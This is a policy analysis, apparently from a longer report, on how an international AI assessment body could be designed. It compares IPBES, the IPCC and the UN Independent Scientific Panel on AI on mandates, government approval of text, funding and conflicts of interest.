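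The word "benefits" still caused difficulty, partly because nature also brings disease and crop pests. In 2017 the Plenary endorsed "nature's contributions to people" for use in its assessments. Sandra Díaz, Unai Pascual and colleagues explained the change in the journal *Science* in January 2018. Contributions could be positive or negative. Assessors could describe them using 18 general categories, which allowed comparison between places, or using a context-specific approach, which let a community describe its relations with nature in its own terms.

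This time some of the leading researchers on ecosystem services objected. Rudolf de Groot, Robert Costanza and colleagues replied that ecosystem services already were nature's contributions to people, and critics of the change expected the new term to cause confusion. Their concern was reasonable, because officials had spent years learning the old vocabulary and the platform kept "ecosystem services" in its own name. The broader term made room for people who would not work under the old one, but it did not end the argument. Wiegleb and Bruns cite several studies suggesting that a market-oriented view of biodiversity still dominates the platform's work.

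The makeup of the platform's leadership may have contributed to this. According to Compagnon and Cramer, observers noticed that social scientists were almost absent from its early governance. By 2015, social scientists held four of the 25 seats on the expert panel.

### Indigenous and local knowledge

Indigenous and local knowledge is often oral and comes from communities' long experience of particular places and species. At Busan, Argentina, Brazil and four other countries opposed naming traditional knowledge as a source. They argued that the meeting had no mandate to decide on behalf of Indigenous communities, and they feared that naming it would prejudge separate treaty talks on sharing the profits from genetic resources, which were due to conclude that October. Brazil had called for the use of traditional knowledge a year earlier, so its objection seems to have been more about those talks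 than about the knowledge itself. The final principles included traditional and Indigenous knowledge.

IPBES then did more than earlier global assessments to include Indigenous and local knowledge. It set up a task force, held dialogue workshops with Indigenous and local communities, and invited knowledge holders to serve as authors and reviewers. Wiegleb and Bruns accept that this gave such knowledge a more prominent place than it has at the IPCC, but they found that routine procedures worked against it. The selection criteria favoured senior academics, and one interviewee described the process as "scientists selecting scientists". Authors were advised to search scientific databases and avoid focusing on literature published outside journals. Oral knowledge was also hard to fit into a written report.

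This is good evidence about the procedures, though it comes mainly from authors and administrators, and it cannot show how fairer procedures would have changed the report. The platform's own measures will not show this either. In 2026 the Plenary adopted progress indicators, one of which tracks whether summaries include information on Indigenous and local knowledge. A summary could meet that standard with a paragraph that changed none of its conclusions. At the same meeting, the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services welcomed the recognition of knowledge holders but criticised the failure to recognise their right to self-determination.

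A lack of money also limits participation. The Plenary has urged the governments that nominate Indigenous and local representatives to pay for their attendance, so their participation depends partly on governments that their communities may be in dispute with.

### The Nexus negotiation

Governments had pursued national interests at the platform well before 2024. Wiegleb and Bruns's interviewees recalled that during talks on the 2019 global assessment, China checked how maps showed Taiwan, and the United States objected to references to gender. But delegates at the Plenary in Windhoek, Namibia, in December 2024 described the politics there as unprecedented.

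Two reports were on the agenda. The transformative change assessment covered the underlying causes of biodiversity loss, including colonialism and the pursuit of economic growth, and many delegates expected a fight over it. The Nexus assessment, on the links between biodiversity, water, food and health, looked more conventional. It had taken 165 experts three years, and governments had already had three chances to comment.

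The nexus assessment was much the harder of the two to negotiate. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2024) lists disputes over meat consumption, armed conflict, farm subsidies and whether the title should mention climate change. Some developing countries disliked the label "food first" for a scenario in which prioritizing food production damaged the environment. A sentence linking consumption in one part of the world to land use and biodiversity loss elsewhere nearly caused the negotiation to collapse. Delegates did not adopt the summary at the Saturday evening session as planned, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, and the talks took twice the scheduled 16 hours.

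Meanwhile, a separate working group finished the transformative change summary on time and kept its discussion of capitalism and neoliberalism intact. The most likely explanation is that governments fight hardest over sentences that could affect their trade. Unlike a statement about capitalism in general, one about meat or subsidies might threaten particular exports.

The meeting's organisation made matters worse. Two working groups met at the same time, and Brazil had sent a single delegate who could not attend both, so it reserved the right to reopen texts in the final plenary. It then reopened the transformative change summary, the first time a member had introduced substantive changes at that stage. Several small delegations also struggled to follow both groups and regretted the lack of interpretation. Some countries had sent scientists, and others had sent experienced negotiators from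 foreign ministries.

Both assessments passed. According to the bulletin, the experts protected the scientific integrity of the Nexus text, although some participants found it "overly caveated". Recruitment may suffer lasting damage. Several governments spoke of a loss of trust, and Douglas Beard, who co-chaired the Nexus talks, warned that it could become harder to find scientists willing to volunteer years of work. Governments plan to negotiate summaries one at a time at later sessions.

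### Money and membership in 2026

In January 2026 the United States, a founding member, announced that it would withdraw. When the Plenary met in Manchester the following month, the platform's chair, David Obura, acknowledged the funding gap this would leave and said the platform needed to raise $2.5 million a year, about a quarter of the $9.9 million that governments had provisionally budgeted for 2026. Pledges from France, Japan and the United Kingdom came to only about half of the $2.5 million. The United Kingdom pledged £500,000, after giving £1.3 million in 2025.

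Membership nevertheless rose to 153 as six more countries joined, including Poland and Rwanda. But the Plenary noted "with concern" how few members pay into the trust fund. The choice of voluntary funding at Busan made it easy for governments to join but also let them do so without paying. The loss of American scientists could matter as much as the loss of money, since the United States, Australia and Western Europe had nominated most of the experts for the 2019 assessment.

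The Manchester meeting also received an external review of the work programme, which runs to 2030. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the review found high productivity, scientific integrity and growing visibility. It also reports that the review found weak use of the results by governments and strain from running several assessments at once. Latin American and Caribbean members asked for shorter summaries in simpler language. The business and biodiversity summary that governments had just approved contained ten key messages, 29 background messages, six figures and seven tables.

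Delegates put off acting on the review and asked for costed proposals for the next Plenary, in the second half of 2027. They also postponed choosing a new assessment topic until then, although pollution was the clear favourite. The delay was reasonable for an organisation short of money and staff, but it meant that governments would wait well over a year to decide whether to study a subject they had already identified as important.

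### What carries over to AI

The dispute over capacity building is likely to recur in an AI body. Most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they have the same reason to ask for training as well as reports as Brazil had in 2008. The body will probably need to offer some training to win broad support. Giving training its own budget would be safer, so that a funding shortfall does not force the body to choose between teaching officials and finishing an assessment.

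IPBES's conceptual framework is also worth imitating. Some people use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe, while others use it to mean protecting users from discrimination or fraud. An assessment body could put both under a broad heading and assess the evidence for each separately. It should do this early, because IPBES changed its main term after it had begun publishing and had to explain why.

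Two practical lessons from Windhoek are that governments should not negotiate two difficult texts at the same time, and that organisers should expect the worst disputes over findings with commercial consequences. For AI, those disputes might be more about openly downloadable models or the effects of restricting chip exports than about the distant future of humanity.

IPBES's rule on new topics would not suit an AI body well. Scientists can identify a danger, but the Plenary must agree to study it. If members choose a topic in late 2027 and use the fast-track procedure, which takes a little over two years, the report will appear in about 2030. Biodiversity loss is urgent, but a careful account of it stays useful for years. If the recent trend that METR measured continued, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double about ten times between the Manchester meeting and 2030.

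The platform's history is even less useful as a guide to handling secret evidence. The 2019 assessment drew on about 15,000 references, and most of the data on species and ecosystems are public. Governments in Windhoek argued over how to describe evidence that everyone in the room could examine, whereas an AI body may never see the internal company tests it most needs. A major member's departure could also do more harm to an AI body than to IPBES. American forests and fisheries remain open to study when the United States leaves IPBES, but many of the companies that hold secret evidence on AI are American, and their evidence could become harder to obtain.

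The concentration of AI development does make access easier for an assessor to negotiate. Agreements with a handful of companies would cover most frontier models, whereas no biodiversity body could negotiate access with everyone who farms, fishes or cuts down trees.

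## Setting the mandate and the role of governments

The founders of an assessment body must decide who commissions it, who chooses its questions, who writes its rules, who approves its text, and who pays for and hosts it. The IPCC and IPBES give member governments a large part in all five decisions. The two AI efforts do not let governments approve the final text.

| Decision | IPCC | IPBES | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
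|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it? | Two UN agencies, in 1988 | 94 governments, in 2012 | The UN General Assembly, in 2025 | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit |
| Who chooses the questions? | Governments agree each report's outline | The Plenary, mainly from governments' requests | The panel, within a subject the Assembly set | The chair and writers, within a remit on general-purpose AI |
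| Who writes the rules? | The Plenary | The Plenary | Mostly the panel itself | The chair and organisers, with no plenary |
| Who approves the text? | Governments, line by line, though scientists can refuse changes | Governments, line by line, though authors can refuse changes | The panel | The writers, after comments from government nominees |
| Who pays and hosts? | Governments give voluntarily; the World Meteorological Organization hosts | Governments give voluntarily; the UN Environment Programme hosts | The UN, from existing resources and voluntary gifts | The British government |

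### Who commissions the body

A summit can commission a report quickly, but it gives the report a weak mandate. Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, which was devoted to safety. The first edition came out 14 months later, ahead of the Paris summit, where US Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than safety. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts this with his predecessor Kamala Harris's call at Bletchley to address the full spectrum of AI risk. A summit series has no permanent members and each host sets the agenda, so no government has to take an interest in the next edition.

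The UN Panel has a firmer basis. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created it by consensus on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The resolution allows the Assembly to review the panel at its 82nd session and decide whether it continues. That session opens in September 2027, four months after the panel's next report is due and well before the first members' terms end in February 2029. Governments that dislike the report cannot rewrite it, but they can use the review to try to end the panel.

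Governments negotiating the UN's scientific panel on AI disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. The first draft, in March 2025, had two bodies: a 40-member advisory committee elected by the General Assembly and a group of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General (Morse, Trager and Lall, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). According to Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, 2026). High-income countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Governments broadly agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies.

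Oweke took part in the dispute, but the public statements from the day the General Assembly adopted the resolution fit this account (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected robust capacity building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first.

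The high-income countries got the structure they wanted, with no government council or plenary. Developing countries got geographical balance, one of the two co-chairs and a commitment that the panel's work would support capacity building. The Assembly can hold up to two sessions a year where the co-chairs report on their work and hear governments' views.

The consensus ended less than six months later, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that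 the delegate also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian state institutions.

The vote tally understates the problem, because American companies hold much of the evidence the panel needs. But a government plenary might not have kept the United States' support. The United States had a seat in the IPBES Plenary and a say over every line of its summaries, and still announced its withdrawal from IPBES a month before this vote.

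### Who chooses the questions

Resolution 79/325 sets the panel's subject and leaves the choice of questions to its members. They must synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they decide when a thematic brief is necessary.

Letting the panel choose its own questions avoids the delays of the IPBES rule on new topics, but governments may ignore answers to questions they did not ask. The panel could reduce this risk with little effort by collecting governments' questions at its sessions with the General Assembly, then publishing a list of those it declined and why.

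The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe what a policy would probably achieve but may not recommend it. For example, it could report that outside testers find faults that developers miss, but not that governments should require outside testing. The distinction can become very fine. *IPBES 12 Highlights* (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from IPBES's February 2026 session. A delegate pointed out that a chapter said businesses "must" consider the needs of society, but the summary did not use the word. Its authors had avoided "must" because it could seem prescriptive, and delegates agreed on "have to".

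The resolution also excludes military AI, and negotiators widened this exclusion between drafts. In the United Nations' third revised draft (2025), from June, it covered only the resolution itself. The fourth draft, from July, extended it to the panel's activities, and the final text kept this wording. The restriction will complicate work on cyberattacks, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an army's. The panel can assess this capability from civilian evidence, but governments could object if it discusses military uses.

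### Who writes the rules

The resolution has rules on electing co-chairs, setting up working groups and disclosing conflicts of interest, but none on how members approve a report, handle disagreements or treat unpublished evidence, or on who reviews their drafts. Oweke explains that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on fuller principles. The plenary decides such matters at the IPCC and IPBES. After the February vote, the British delegate urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

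Leaving the rules to a plenary can be worse. In 2025, governments founded a UN panel on chemicals, waste and pollution and gave it a plenary. The plenary met in February 2026, in the same week as IPBES, and geopolitical tensions complicated its elections. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* described the panel as still lacking basic institutional arrangements and suggested that IPBES might be able to produce a report on pollution faster. But IPBES had just postponed its own choice of topic, so neither body was ready to start the assessment of pollution that governments wanted.

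The UN Panel on AI was able to publish its *Preliminary Report* less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members, partly because it did not have to wait for governments to agree on procedures. The lack of rules is likely to cause problems later, when a company or government disputes a finding and asks how the panel reached it. If the panel writes the procedure only after the complaint, the critic can reasonably suspect that it chose a procedure to suit its finding.

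Rules also give small delegations grounds to object. In Manchester, one IPBES member complained that an evening negotiating session had been held only in English, and cited two rules of procedure. The chair replied that these rules applied only to the full Plenary. The member warned that, if so, it would not agree to working groups in future, but it accepted English as an exception. After 13 years, IPBES had still not settled whether French-speaking delegates were entitled to interpretation in the working groups where governments negotiate the text.

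Founders can avoid a delayed start and a later dispute by including default rules in the founding text. IPBES members, for example, have yet to agree on a permanent policy for admitting observers, so they use an interim procedure, under which they welcomed 85 new observers in February 2026. The founding text of an AI body could similarly provide that rules written and published by the experts apply until governments agree on others. These rules should at least establish who has the final say on the text of reports, how members record dissent and who reviews drafts.

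### Who approves the text

Line-by-line approval gives governments the most detailed control. One example is the 2026 IPBES assessment of business and biodiversity, which examines how companies depend on nature, how they damage it and how they can measure both. The Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *At the interface of science and policy* (2026), an observer's account, describes the procedure in the room, and the bulletin's reports cover the stages before and after.

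1. Before the session, reviewers comment on drafts and the authors revise them. This assessment received more than 6,000 comments.
2. At the session, a co-chair reads out a line of the summary for policymakers and invites comments. A delegate proposes a change.
3. The authors, sitting on the stage, accept or reject the change according to the evidence in the underlying chapter.
4. If delegates still disagree, the co-chair puts the words in square brackets. Small informal groups look for a compromise.
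5. When nobody objects to the paragraph any longer, the co-chair moves on.
6. The Plenary approves the finished summary and accepts the chapters, which it does not negotiate line by line. The authors then correct the chapters where necessary to make them consistent with the summary.

Credibility is most at risk in the last step, when authors may have to adjust chapters to fit a summary that governments negotiated, although readers expect the summary to follow from the chapters. IPBES limits these adjustments to editorial changes and corrections.

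The working group began on Tuesday 3 February. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2026* records that the group's text had about 14,000 words, although the agreed limit was 8,500. The authors said their latest edits in response to governments' comments had made it longer. On Friday delegates worked past 11 p.m. On Saturday the co-chairs began taking whole paragraphs instead of reading out every sentence. According to The Biodiversity Consultancy's *The IPBES Assessment* (2026), the talks ended at 11:59 p.m. The Plenary approved the summary on Sunday without further comment.

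### What five days of negotiation changed

The hardest dispute to settle was over subsidies. The draft gave figures by sector for public subsidies that drive nature's decline, including those for agriculture and fossil fuels. Some governments wanted these figures removed. On Friday, other governments objected that they had agreed to drop the figures from a key message only because a longer background message would include them. On Saturday, the authors offered to name the sectors without the amounts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 7 February 2026*. One member strongly opposed naming any sector and suggested putting the details in a chapter and citing it in a footnote.

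The published text, IPBES's *Summary for policymakers* of the business and biodiversity assessment (2026), follows that member's suggestion closely. It reports $2.4 trillion of environmentally harmful public subsidies in 2023 and $4.9 trillion of harmful private finance. It then notes "considerable differences between business sectors", with a footnote on where to find them. The evidence was kept, but a finance minister who reads only the main text will not learn from this passage which industries receive the money.

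The totals came from a UN Environment Programme report that appeared after the assessment was finished. Some delegates warned against using numbers that were not in the chapters. A number added during a negotiation has not gone through the assessment's review. Members of an AI body would still be tempted to make such late updates, because approval might come months after the evidence cut-off.

The next table draws on the bulletin's reports, including Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 February 2026*, to show other changes.

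| Subject | Text or proposal in dispute | What delegates agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which businesses operate | They are "not compatible" with a just and sustainable future | They are "not always compatible" with it |
| Disclosure | "Requiring" businesses to disclose information about their activities | "Collecting and sharing comparable information, including through disclosure mechanisms" |
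| Consent of Indigenous peoples | Businesses "must respect" it, or merely "can seek" it | Businesses "should recognize and respect" it |
| Indigenous lands under threat | A delegate questioned the percentage | "Approximately" 60%, with a caution because few studies exist |
| Sharing technology | A delegation wanted to add technology "transfer" as a source of opportunities | No change, because the authors had no evidence for it |

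The first two changes weakened the text. The question about Indigenous lands improved it, because the draft had stated a figure with more confidence than a few studies could support. Governments also added material that many companies would dislike. At members' repeated request, the summary mentions alternatives to conventional economic growth, including "degrowth".

The authors' right to refuse changes mattered, but it did not keep every sentence close to its source. One chapter described how trade-distorting subsidies hurt "low income and poorly resourced producers". A delegate suggested using that phrase, but others insisted on "developing countries". The published sentence refers to the effects on all countries, "especially" developing ones. This turned a claim about poor producers into one about countries, which is easier to use in trade talks.

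Observers disagreed about the process. Groom, Kontoleon and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of Key Themes and Observations from the IPBES12 Meeting*, praised the chairs and authors for skilfully balancing ideological differences. An observer quoted by Bansard and colleagues feared the "IPCC-ification of IPBES", meaning that its negotiations were becoming as heated as those on climate.

### Whether approval makes governments use a report

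The main argument for approval is that governments find it hard to dispute a text they have accepted. Bommasani cites a 2017 study by Riousset and colleagues, which found that approved IPCC summaries have a "perceived binding force". Negotiators in the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen the content of these summaries. This is a benefit, but it commits governments to a description of the problem, not to acting on it. IPBES approves its summaries in much the same way, yet its external review found that governments made too little use of them.

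Government approval may also discourage a body from discussing extreme outcomes. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that seeking consensus had led the IPCC to focus on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because people can agree on those. That year's IPCC range for sea-level rise left out a possible rapid acceleration in polar ice flow, which scientists could not yet model well. Scientists also need to agree among themselves, so an expert panel with no government plenary could make the same mistake. The danger is greater for AI because, as Bommasani points out, experts disagree most about extreme risks.

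Speed is only a limited objection to government approval. Five days of negotiation would add little time to an annual report, although waiting for the next Plenary can take much longer. IPBES is considering technical papers that would not need the Plenary's approval, but some members wonder how much influence these would have. An AI body that wanted government approval could require it only for the annual report and let experts issue thematic briefs on their own authority.

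### A government council with majority voting

In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN resolution, Morse and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a compromise between letting governments control the text and isolating the panel so much that they ignore it.

Under this plan, the General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states for three-year terms. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry would write the annual report. The committee would draw on four working groups covering capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. The council would approve the choice of experts and the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. A government that disagreed with a passage could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the wording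 would also take two-thirds of the council.

No single government could block a sentence. In Manchester, the member that opposed naming any sector would have needed 26 allies to remove the names. Without that support, it could only have added a footnote stating its objection, so readers would have seen both.

The council would still have considerable power. If all 40 governments voted, 27 could rewrite a finding against the experts' wishes, whereas IPBES authors can refuse a change that the evidence does not support. Fourteen governments could also block approval of the whole report. As a partial safeguard, Morse and colleagues would have the working groups publish preliminary reports before the council voted, so anyone could compare the versions if governments then deleted a finding. It would be safer to also let the experts refuse changes, and to let them publish the report with recorded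 objections if the council failed to approve it.

The proposal answers the worry about isolation well, at least for the 40 governments with seats. They would help choose the experts and would have to take a position on the report. The other 153 UN members would have less reason to feel responsible for the report. Morse and colleagues want the leading AI countries to have seats by convention, but a convention cannot make a government take part, as the US position on the UN Panel shows.

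### A scientific conference in place of governments

Bommasani proposed giving the task of building consensus to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes summarising evidence from helping scientists reach agreement, and considers the International AI Safety Report the best summary available but finds no established process for reaching agreement on AI policy. NeurIPS could start with a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and public debates, with surveys of researchers' views before and after the conference.

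The proposed subjects are narrow and technical, such as which tests of AI models are valid and reliable enough for regulators to use, and how to choose the threshold above which a rule applies to a model. The Biden administration, for example, required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good indicator of risk.

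Isolation is a bigger problem for this proposal than for the Oxford one. Bommasani thinks a process that convinces AI scientists will probably convince policymakers too, but the fate of the Global Biodiversity Assessment is strong evidence against this. NeurIPS also depends heavily on industry funding. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks the conference can manage it with rules on conflicts of interest.

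Influence does not always require governments' approval, however. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Officials who enforce the law need to know what those methods are, so they have a reason to read a consensus statement that they did not negotiate. NeurIPS could be a useful place to assess such questions, but it would be a poor place to assess job losses or the concentration of computing power, because the governments most affected would want to take part.

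An AI body would probably do best to require governments to comment on the draft by a fixed date, publish their comments with the experts' replies, and leave the final wording to the experts. Governments would then have a reason to read the draft carefully, and none could delay the report. However, they could disown the findings more easily than if they had approved them.

### Who pays for and hosts the body

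Britain has been the main sponsor of the International AI Safety Report. Its AI Security Institute helped organise the writing of the first edition, and Morse and colleagues wanted the institute as vice-chair of one of their working groups because of this experience. A single sponsor can hire staff quickly and set a budget without anyone else's agreement. But the series could end if the British government's priorities change, and other governments may see it as a British project.

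The UN Panel's finances are less secure than its mandate. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", meaning without new money from the regular budget. Members receive no pay, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, including travel support for participants from developing countries, and requires the UN to publish these contributions.

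An AI company could therefore help pay for an assessment of its own products. Disclosing the gift would let readers see the conflict of interest but would not remove it. The founders of a new body could refuse money from companies that develop frontier models, or accept it only for a common fund that donors have no control over. They could also limit each donor to a tenth of the budget, so that losing one would not cause a crisis. That would take at least ten substantial donors, which may be hard to find. IPBES still has too few donors, and its fundraising post had been vacant for several years when its Plenary met in Manchester.

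Sources conflict on which UN office runs the panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give this role to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and preferred to draw on many agencies through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. Yet ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* presents the panel as part of the office's own work on science. The resolution does not name a host but asks the Secretary-General to use capacities from across the UN, including the working group's.

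Secretary-General António Guterres settled how the secretariat would be run in a speech to the panel's members, which the United Nations published. Amandeep Singh Gill, the envoy who heads ODET, leads and coordinates the secretariat. The International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO also provide staff, so it is shared, as governments wanted.

The choice matters because UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations. Oweke says some lobby governments or interpret rules to suit themselves. Governments meant the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, but an office that prepares meetings and circulates drafts can easily influence what goes into them. The panel's rules could limit this by making secretariat staff answer to the co-chairs on anything that affects a report's content.

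## Choosing members and managing their interests

When experts have the final say over a report, as they do on the UN Panel, much depends on who they are. Choosing them is awkward in AI because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. A body can exclude these people, admit them as members who declare their interests, or consult them as witnesses and reviewers with no say over the findings.

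### Excluding company experts, admitting them or hearing them as witnesses

The European Union bars anyone who works for, or is under contract to, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models from the scientific panel that helps it enforce the AI Act. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that companies will succeed in legal challenges to decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial. An assessment body makes no decisions that a company could challenge in court, so losing readers' trust is a greater risk to it. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict of interest or bias may undermine a report no matter how competent its panel is.

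Outsiders can easily check whether the body excludes company employees, but excluding them deprives it of knowledge. People who have run safety tests are more likely than other readers to notice what is missing from the tests a company publishes. A ban on employees also misses less visible ties. As Oweke points out in his Council on Foreign Relations article, industry funds much of AI research, so a professor whose laboratory depends on company gifts could be admitted under a rule based only on employment.

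Admitting AI company employees gives the experts first-hand knowledge while they decide what the evidence means. But these employees owe their company confidentiality, and their careers may depend on its goodwill. They also see draft findings about competitors before the public does.

Experts whose interests disqualify them from membership can still serve as witnesses, supplying facts without shaping the conclusions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, brings in such people as "invited specialists" when it needs their knowledge. They contribute information but take no part in evaluating whether a substance causes cancer. The International AI Safety Report uses companies as reviewers, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. However, witnesses choose what to reveal, and may not be there to correct a misreading of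 their evidence months later. Reviewers' comments can also change a text without readers knowing, unless the body publishes the comments.

The witness role seems the best default for employees of frontier developers. An assessor mostly needs facts from them: which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, and what happened. The case for making them members is stronger when the body needs a judgement that few outsiders could make, such as whether a training method will keep working at a larger scale.

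### The pollinator dispute

IPBES admitted company scientists to one of its first assessments, on pollinators and food production. Two of the 62 selected experts, whose names became known in 2014, worked for pesticide makers. IPBES lists Christian Maus of Bayer among the 11 authors for the opening chapter, and Helen Thompson of Syngenta among the ten for the chapter on what drives changes in pollinators, which had to cover pesticides. Both firms sold neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides suspected of harming bees, and the European Union had restricted three of these in 2013.

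CropLife International, the pesticide industry's trade association, had nominated both scientists. Under IPBES's guide to producing assessments, governments should nominate 80% of the selected experts and organisations the other 20%. Nomination by organisations helps scientific societies and conservation groups take part, but trade associations can use it too.

*First thematic assessment on pollination* (Duperray, Hrabanski and Oubenal, 2017) reports that many scientists saw a conflict of interest in having two agrochemical company scientists as lead authors, one that threatened the credibility of IPBES as a whole. Other experts thought the two would bring a different kind of knowledge or help the results spread inside the companies. Larigauderie responded for IPBES in *Pollinator assessment*, a letter to *Nature* dated 15 January 2015. That week the IPBES Plenary, meeting in Bonn, adopted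 a conflict-of-interest policy similar to the IPCC's. Both company scientists remained lead authors.

The finished assessment did not clear their employers' products. Potts, Imperatriz-Fonseca and colleagues (2016), in *Summary for policymakers of the assessment report*, considered it well established that insecticides can kill or harm pollinators in controlled experiments. They reported recent evidence, which they rated incomplete, that neonicotinoids reduced the survival and reproduction of wild pollinators at exposures found in real fields. They found the evidence on managed honeybee colonies conflicting and left that question unresolved.

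If the companies had steered the report to serve their interests, it would probably have been less critical of neonicotinoids. Subtler influence is harder to rule out. A manufacturer would welcome the word "unresolved", but it was also a fair description of the honeybee studies at the time. To judge whether the companies influenced the wording, an outsider would need to know who drafted the pesticide passages and how they changed. Nor can the report be compared with a version written without the two scientists. Nine co-authors, outside reviewers and government approval limited what any one person could do to the chapter, so the result may reflect those checks more than the wisdom of the selection.

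Duperray and colleagues argue that IPBES considered experts' scientific and policy positions when recruiting them, and that this process toned down the controversy over pesticides. If they are right, a carefully balanced team can produce a milder text even when no company gets the outcome it wants.

The damage to trust is easier to establish. IPBES chose the authors before it had a policy for judging them, so its critics had no decision on the two cases to examine. However, excluding the two would not have stopped the industry from objecting. When Europe's science academies criticised neonicotinoids, a Syngenta scientist called their report "highly selective and biased" in comments published by the Science Media Centre.

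IPBES nominees now fill in a conflict-of-interest form when they apply. Contributing authors, whom the lead authors bring in to supply text, graphs or data for part of a chapter, normally do not. An AI body should require contributing authors to fill in the form too, because a company engineer who supplies one graph of test results could affect a finding more than a lead author does.

### Who sits on the UN Panel

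The UN Panel's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The UN's *FAQ* reports over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 applications per seat. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office (ODET) reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40 people, taking account of expertise, discipline, geography, gender and governments' nominations. The General Assembly appointed all 40 to three-year terms. The members are 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions.

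The US delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel, the Inquirer reported. The complaint has some basis. The UN General Assembly's resolution required published criteria but no published reasons for the choices, and the three organisations that reviewed the candidates also staff the secretariat. Publishing a short note on what each member adds would have taken little effort.

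The resolution bars UN employees and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. A June 2025 UN draft limited only nationality. The affiliation limit prevents any company or university from holding three seats. Princeton and ETH Zurich, with two members each, are already at the limit.

Maria Ressa, the co-chair, told a General Assembly briefing in June that 33 countries were represented on the panel, according to the automatic transcript, UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). But the official list, UN's *Panel Members*, has 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Nationality is an imperfect guide to what members know. Eight members hold posts at American universities, but only two of them are listed under the United States. The members listed under Burkina Faso, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint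 Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal all have university posts in Europe or North America. They may know their home countries well, but a panel that wants to understand how AI performs in Senegalese clinics should also ask where its members have worked.

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. The list shows Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. A broader count would add founders of smaller firms, such as Román Orús of Multiverse Computing, and Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models.

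Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but the panel drafted its first report in seven working groups. If each member joined one, each group would have about six people, and a single company employee would have much more influence. Yoshua Bengio told the Assembly that members ranked and chose their own groups, and that everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. This openness helps other members notice slanted passages.

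None of the panel's 40 members lists a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, but those who work for other companies may still have a stake in findings about the two firms. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, compete with OpenAI. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced in September that the panel's first thematic brief examined an incident at OpenAI.

### What members declare and who can see it

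Governments tightened the UN Panel's disclosure rule during negotiations. An early draft (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, while the final resolution requires full disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term. The resolution does not require the declarations to be published, although it does require this for donors' contributions.

A week after the *Preliminary Report* appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and for including no declarations of individual members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They also asked why the report gave so much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's most prominent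 members study. The evidence may justify that emphasis, but readers cannot tell without an account of how the panel ranked its topics.

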